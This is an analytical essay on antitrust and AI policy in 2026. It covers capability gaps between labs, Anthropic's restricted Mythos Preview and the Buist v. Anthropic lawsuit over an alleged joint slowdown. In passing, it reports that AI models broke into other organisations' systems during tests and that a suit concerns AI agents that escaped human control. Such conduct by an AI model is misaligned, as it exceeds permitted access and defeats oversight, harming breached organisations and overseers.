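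A forum post, *Over eight months of progress in two*, gives another estimate. It compares models by the length of the tasks, in human working time, that they complete with a 50% success rate. The post puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours and extrapolates to 87 hours for Mythos Preview, though the evidence more safely supports a figure above 40. Going from 12 hours to 40 takes 1.7 doublings, and reaching 87 takes almost 2.9. If task length doubles every three to four months, a competitor level with Opus 4.6 would need between 5 and 11 months to catch up with Mythos Preview.

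Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. It later estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023.

| Gap | Months | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview to many other developers | 8–14 | Anthropic's own forecast |
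| Mythos Preview to a competitor level with Opus 4.6 | 5–11 | Extrapolated from older models |
| US models to Chinese models | About 7 | An average that hides large jumps |
| Closed models to open-weight models | About 3 | A year old, and based on general benchmarks |

The gaps between the leading American developers are smaller for models on general release. On a coding test in Anthropic's November comparison, Fable 5.1 scored 32.4%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and Fable 5.2 49.1%. OpenAI therefore trailed Fable 5.2 by less than half the gain between the two Fable versions. If those versions were three months apart (an invented figure), OpenAI would be about five weeks behind. On a test of business tasks, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 53.9%, ahead of Fable 5.2's 51.4%. The length of a developer's lead therefore depends on the task, and on some tasks Anthropic is behind.

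Security skills are harder to compare. GPT-6 Cyber scored 61% on a cybersecurity test and Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%, but each developer's score comes from a different set of tasks, so the figures can't show whether OpenAI was one release behind Mythos 5.2.

Published estimates of the gap between developers usually measure how long ago the leader had a model equal to the follower's current one. If the leader speeds up, this can understate how long the follower will need to catch up. Suppose two developers each gain one point a month on some scale and the leader is six points ahead. The follower needs six months to match the leader's current model. If in-house AI then doubles the leader's pace, after a year the leader has gained 24 points and the follower 12, so the gap is 18 points. The usual measure puts the follower nine months behind, but it will need 18 months to match the leader's newest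 model.

With the lower acceleration estimate of 1.4 times, the wait after a year would be about 11 months. It would be shorter still if the follower was also using its own AI to speed up its research, as seems likely.

The measure has other limits. Outsiders can't start timing if they don't know that a private model exists. If OpenAI matches Mythos but restricts access in the same way, a rejected applicant may be no better off. A company can also be a year ahead in capability and have no power over price, because customers may be happy with an older, cheaper model.

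There is also no agreed number of months that is too long. It would make sense to compare the time before an equally capable, unrestricted model appears with the time people need to prepare. If defenders need five months to repair the flaws a model can find, and an unrestricted equivalent appears after three, the restriction has provided some safety but not enough. If the equivalent appears after two years, defenders had plenty of time, but the developer also had a long period in which to decide who benefited.

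### A safeguard, or a private privilege?

The case for restricting Mythos rests on that period of preparation. In about two months, the first partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Each repair to widely used software protects even people who have never heard of Mythos. Anthropic also found that checking and repairing flaws took longer than finding them, so an immediate general release could have let attackers find many flaws before anyone had repaired them.

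Critics object to the company having this choice at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to an earlier essay by Amodei, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A sincere concern about safety can coincide with the company's interests. The launch partners included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which distribute Anthropic's models through their cloud services, and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Smaller security companies that Anthropic hadn't chosen had to compete with them without the model.

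The critics' objection is stronger for in-house use than for Project Glasswing, where Anthropic had a published and sensible reason to start with software that many people depend on. When Anthropic withholds a model from everyone else but uses it for research, it can extend its lead while the public waits for better safeguards. Its decision to limit employees' use of a model is therefore better evidence of good faith than the pause on sales. Amodei has also promised to experiment with a two-week wait before using new frontier models to help develop their successors.

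Anthropic has now given outside evaluators, including METR, access similar to its employees' access. These evaluators could check whether a model is as dangerous as Anthropic believes and whether Anthropic's staff observe the same limits. But under the terms of METR's autumn assessment, Anthropic could decline requests for information and redact anything that wasn't public. An independent body could also hear appeals from rejected applicants. Neither the checks nor the appeals would require defining a market.

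## The lawsuit over a joint slowdown: power held by several developers together

Anthropic decided on its November pause alone. A company that holds back a product on its own rarely violates antitrust law, but competitors that agree to do so are much more likely to. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI development. The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, concerns power that none of the four companies has by itself, and the court may be able to decide it without defining a market.

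### A deal made in public

The plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. They come from Florida and California and want to represent paying subscribers nationwide, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They allege that the four companies agreed to slow improvements to their competing products, in violation of section 1 of the Sherman Act, which covers agreements. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

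On 12 September Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay urging the industry to slow down together. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each said that day that they agreed. Within three days OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The complaint calls the agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". It cites no internal documents or confidential witnesses.

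The plaintiffs accept that any of the companies may slow down on its own or ask Congress for rules, and they don't allege that the safety concerns are fake. They object to the companies agreeing to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", because subscribers would get less progress for their money.

That harm is hard to measure so soon. The plaintiffs sued six days after the essay was published, when someone with a $20 monthly subscription had paid about $4 since its publication. The plaintiffs say the coordination began in July, but they would need to show that a model was released later, or was worse, because of it. An injunction is easier to justify, since a threatened loss can be enough. Free users would get the same delayed or worse models, but would struggle to claim damages because the law awards them for injury to "business or property".

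Huamani's account of the complaint mentions no relevant market. The proposed class suggests a market for paid chatbot subscriptions, but a class definition doesn't establish which products compete with each other. The companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment, and the court does not appear to have ruled.

### Why the market can wait

Courts define markets mainly to judge whether a company can harm competition. When competitors agree to fix prices or limit output, the agreement is strong evidence of harm, because they would gain little from it if customers could easily go elsewhere. The American Express ruling required a defined market for agreements between suppliers and customers, but noted that agreements between competitors may not need one.

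| Approach | When a court uses it | Need for a market | Possible slowdown case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per se rule | The restraint almost always harms competition | None | Developers agree to release nothing for a year to save money |
| Quick look | The harm is obvious, but the companies may have a justification | A rough outline at most | Developers agree to limit training, with no shared safety work |
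| Rule of reason | The agreement may help customers, or its effect is unclear | Usually a full definition | Developers agree on tests that each model must pass before release |

Under the rule of reason, the subscribers would have to prove substantial harm to competition in a relevant market, so they would have to decide whether that market includes free chatbots, search engines and other companies' models. The companies could then show that the agreement benefits competition, for example by giving customers a product they can trust. If they did, the subscribers could still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would bring the same benefits.

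The plaintiffs will presumably call the slowdown a limit on output. Judges are less familiar with agreements about the pace of innovation than with agreements about price, but authorities have challenged them before. In 1969 the U.S. Department of Justice accused the big American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls, and the case was settled without a trial. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required, even though the companies had not fixed the price of cars.

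The companies will find it harder to defend the agreement by arguing that competition makes AI dangerous. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by warning that low fees would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court held that a defendant can't justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. The developers' position would be stronger if they had agreed on how to test models instead of how fast to build them.

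Judges are more lenient toward safety standards, but companies can abuse those too. In 1980, steel companies that sold metal pipes for wiring in buildings packed a meeting of the association that writes the American electrical code, and the members voted 394 to 390 against approving competing plastic pipes. The steel companies said plastic was a fire hazard, but a jury still found them liable.

### Agreement or parallel opinions?

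The court must first decide whether there was an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused regional phone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court found the complaint inadequate because each company could have had its own reasons not to expand. Four chief executives could likewise each have concluded that AI is moving too fast, especially after several of their models broke into other organisations' systems over the summer. TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026) lists breaches by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models during tests.

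Competitors can form an agreement without signing a contract. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a Texas cinema chain sent the same letter to eight film distributors, naming all eight as recipients, and asked them to require minimum ticket prices for later showings. The Court inferred an agreement from what the distributors did next. It added that it was enough for each distributor to know of the invitation to act together and then take part. The subscribers' theory is similar, but the distributors changed their terms, while a developer that says a slowdown would be wise has not necessarily slowed down.

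Lehane's confirmation adds more than the public praise does, because it shows that three of the companies were in contact. What they discussed matters more, since they could have spent those weeks comparing security incidents without discussing release dates. Lehane did not name SpaceXAI as one of the companies, so the public evidence against it is weaker.

The complaint also treats Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew their conduct was risky. This is poor evidence, since a careful company may ask for legal protection before doing something lawful. A costly delay that made sense only if competitors delayed too would be much better evidence. Anthropic's later delay of its next model doesn't clearly qualify, because Amodei presented it as a step the company would take on its own, though he hoped others would follow.

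### Four developers as one seller

If the four developers slowed down together, they would resemble the single seller in the hypothetical monopolist test. Their products would be worse than they would have been under competition, and an official could watch whether users left for Meta, DeepSeek or a newcomer. If enough did, the market would have to include those companies.

The usual critical loss formula needs changing, though, because a slowdown saves money on training instead of on each user. Suppose the four developers together earn $60 billion a year before training costs and spend $40 billion on training. If they cut training to $30 billion, their profit rises unless they lose more than $10 billion in earnings, so the critical loss is one sixth, or about 17%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a slowdown could be profitable even if many customers left.

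Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are about three months behind closed ones and Chinese models about seven months behind American ones, though some models belong to both groups. If the four developers halved their pace while everyone else kept going, outsiders would close a three-month gap in six months and a seven-month gap in fourteen. The test in the 1982 Guidelines was whether buyers would switch within a year, so whether outsiders belong in the market could depend on which estimate is used. Both times would be longer if outsiders learn partly by copying the leaders' models.

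Once a developer outside the agreement was ahead, many business customers would probably switch to it, because API buyers on OpenRouter responded far more to capability than to price. Consumers might barely notice the slowdown, because they can compare today's ChatGPT with last year's but not with the version they would have had without the agreement. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, which would make a slowdown even harder to notice, because a company that halved that pace would still be improving its models about as fast as it did in 2024 and 2025.

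A group of companies also differs from the imagined monopolist because its members can cheat. If OpenAI promised to wait and then released a model early, customers would leave Claude for ChatGPT, and the agreement would collapse even though those customers had stayed in the market. The collapse would show only that the four companies didn't trust one another. An official would have to distinguish those customers from the ones who left for DeepSeek.

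This evidence will exist only if the slowdown happens. If it doesn't, stable market shares after 12 September would show only that some essays didn't make customers leave. Regulation could also make the evidence misleading. If a law limited every developer to the same pace, customers would stay because no developer could legally move faster, and the four could look like a market of their own even if outsiders were able to compete. A law that covered only American developers would be more informative, since customers could still leave for foreign models.

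### The request for an exemption

Amodei wrote in his essay that the government should mediate developers' safety discussions or at least issue a "narrow waiver" for some of them. Altman replied that the work could begin without an exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a much broader exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Permission to talk about safety wouldn't protect an agreement to delay models.

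Some senators tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would agree to one. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both stricter safety rules and antitrust exemptions. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose a structure for safety talks until the federal government takes the lead.

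"Moat-digging" means protecting a business from new competitors. The charge doesn't fit a slowdown alone very well, because four companies that promise to wait give everyone else time to catch up. It fits better if the companies also get to write rules that newcomers must follow. Safety checks that cost $50 million would take 0.5% of the revenue of a developer with $10 billion in sales, but half the revenue of one with $100 million. President Trump had a different objection, that strong regulation would bankrupt the leading companies. A rule strict enough to do that would do little to protect them from new competitors.

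The companies may not need an exemption for much of what they want. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests. One American law already requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason, and limits damages to the actual loss if the partners notify the government. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust experts published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, the most common view was that the agencies should offer guidance but Congress should not create an exemption. Several experts suggested business review letters, in which the Department of Justice tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan.

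That seems the better answer for shared tests and incident reports, which officials can examine in advance. It is less satisfying for a real slowdown. One of the Chamber's experts argued that the agencies have neither the remit nor the expertise to weigh lost competition against other social benefits. Somebody still has to do this, and if it shouldn't be the agencies or the developers, that leaves legislators.

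### Does racing make AI less safe?

The developers argue that competition makes it too risky for any company to be careful alone. In the July statement cited in the complaint, senior employees of several leading developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

Suppose three more months of testing would cut the chance of a serious accident from 4% to 2%, and an accident would cost the developer $20 billion and other people $180 billion. The testing would be worth $4 billion to everyone together but only $0.4 billion to the developer. The developer would lose $2 billion in sales if it waited and its competitors didn't, so it releases the model without the extra testing. If all of them waited, none would lose sales to the others, and the testing would be worth doing.

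Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, has argued the opposite, that competition reduces the risks of AI. There are good reasons to think it can, since business customers can leave a careless developer, and models from several developers are less likely to share every fault. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, goes further and says AI could "kill us all" if "private self-serving agreements" control its safety.

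Both sides are probably right about different harms. Competition should reduce faults that drive customers away, but it should do much less to prevent harm to people who aren't customers, such as the victims of the hacking incidents of 2026. It can also lead developers to release models sooner, as when pressure from Microsoft led Google to speed up the public trial of Bard.

This supports coordination, but not necessarily the kind described in the complaint. In the example, the developers could all agree to wait three months and then do no testing, which would save them money and leave the risk at 4%. An agreement about pace makes people safer only if the developers use the extra time well, and outsiders need some way to check that they do.

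### The same share, three outcomes

Suppose four developers each have a quarter of the market, so the HHI is 2,500. They could race, agree to test more, or agree to wait and test nothing. The HHI is the same in all three cases, but the danger to the public differs.

The HHI also treats companies as independent when they may not be. In Menlo's survey of enterprise API use, Anthropic had 32%, OpenAI 25% and Google 20%. Squared separately, those shares add 2,049 points to the index. If the three acted as one seller with 77%, they would add 5,929.

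Either kind of agreement is easier with fewer companies, because fewer pairs of them must trust each other. Four developers have six such pairs, while ten have forty-five. A merger could therefore help the remaining developers delay a dangerous model, but it could also help them delay a useful one or weaken its safeguards without fear of a more careful competitor. An official needs test results and release plans, as well as sales figures, to tell which is happening.

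A court could also impose caution on several developers without any agreement between them. In November 2026 four advocacy groups sued the *Buist* defendants and Meta in San Francisco over AI agents that had escaped human control. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a California law that covers unfair business practices generally and doesn't require a relevant market. If the groups won and a judge ordered the same safeguards for all five companies, none would lose customers to the others by complying, and subscribers would have no private agreement to challenge.
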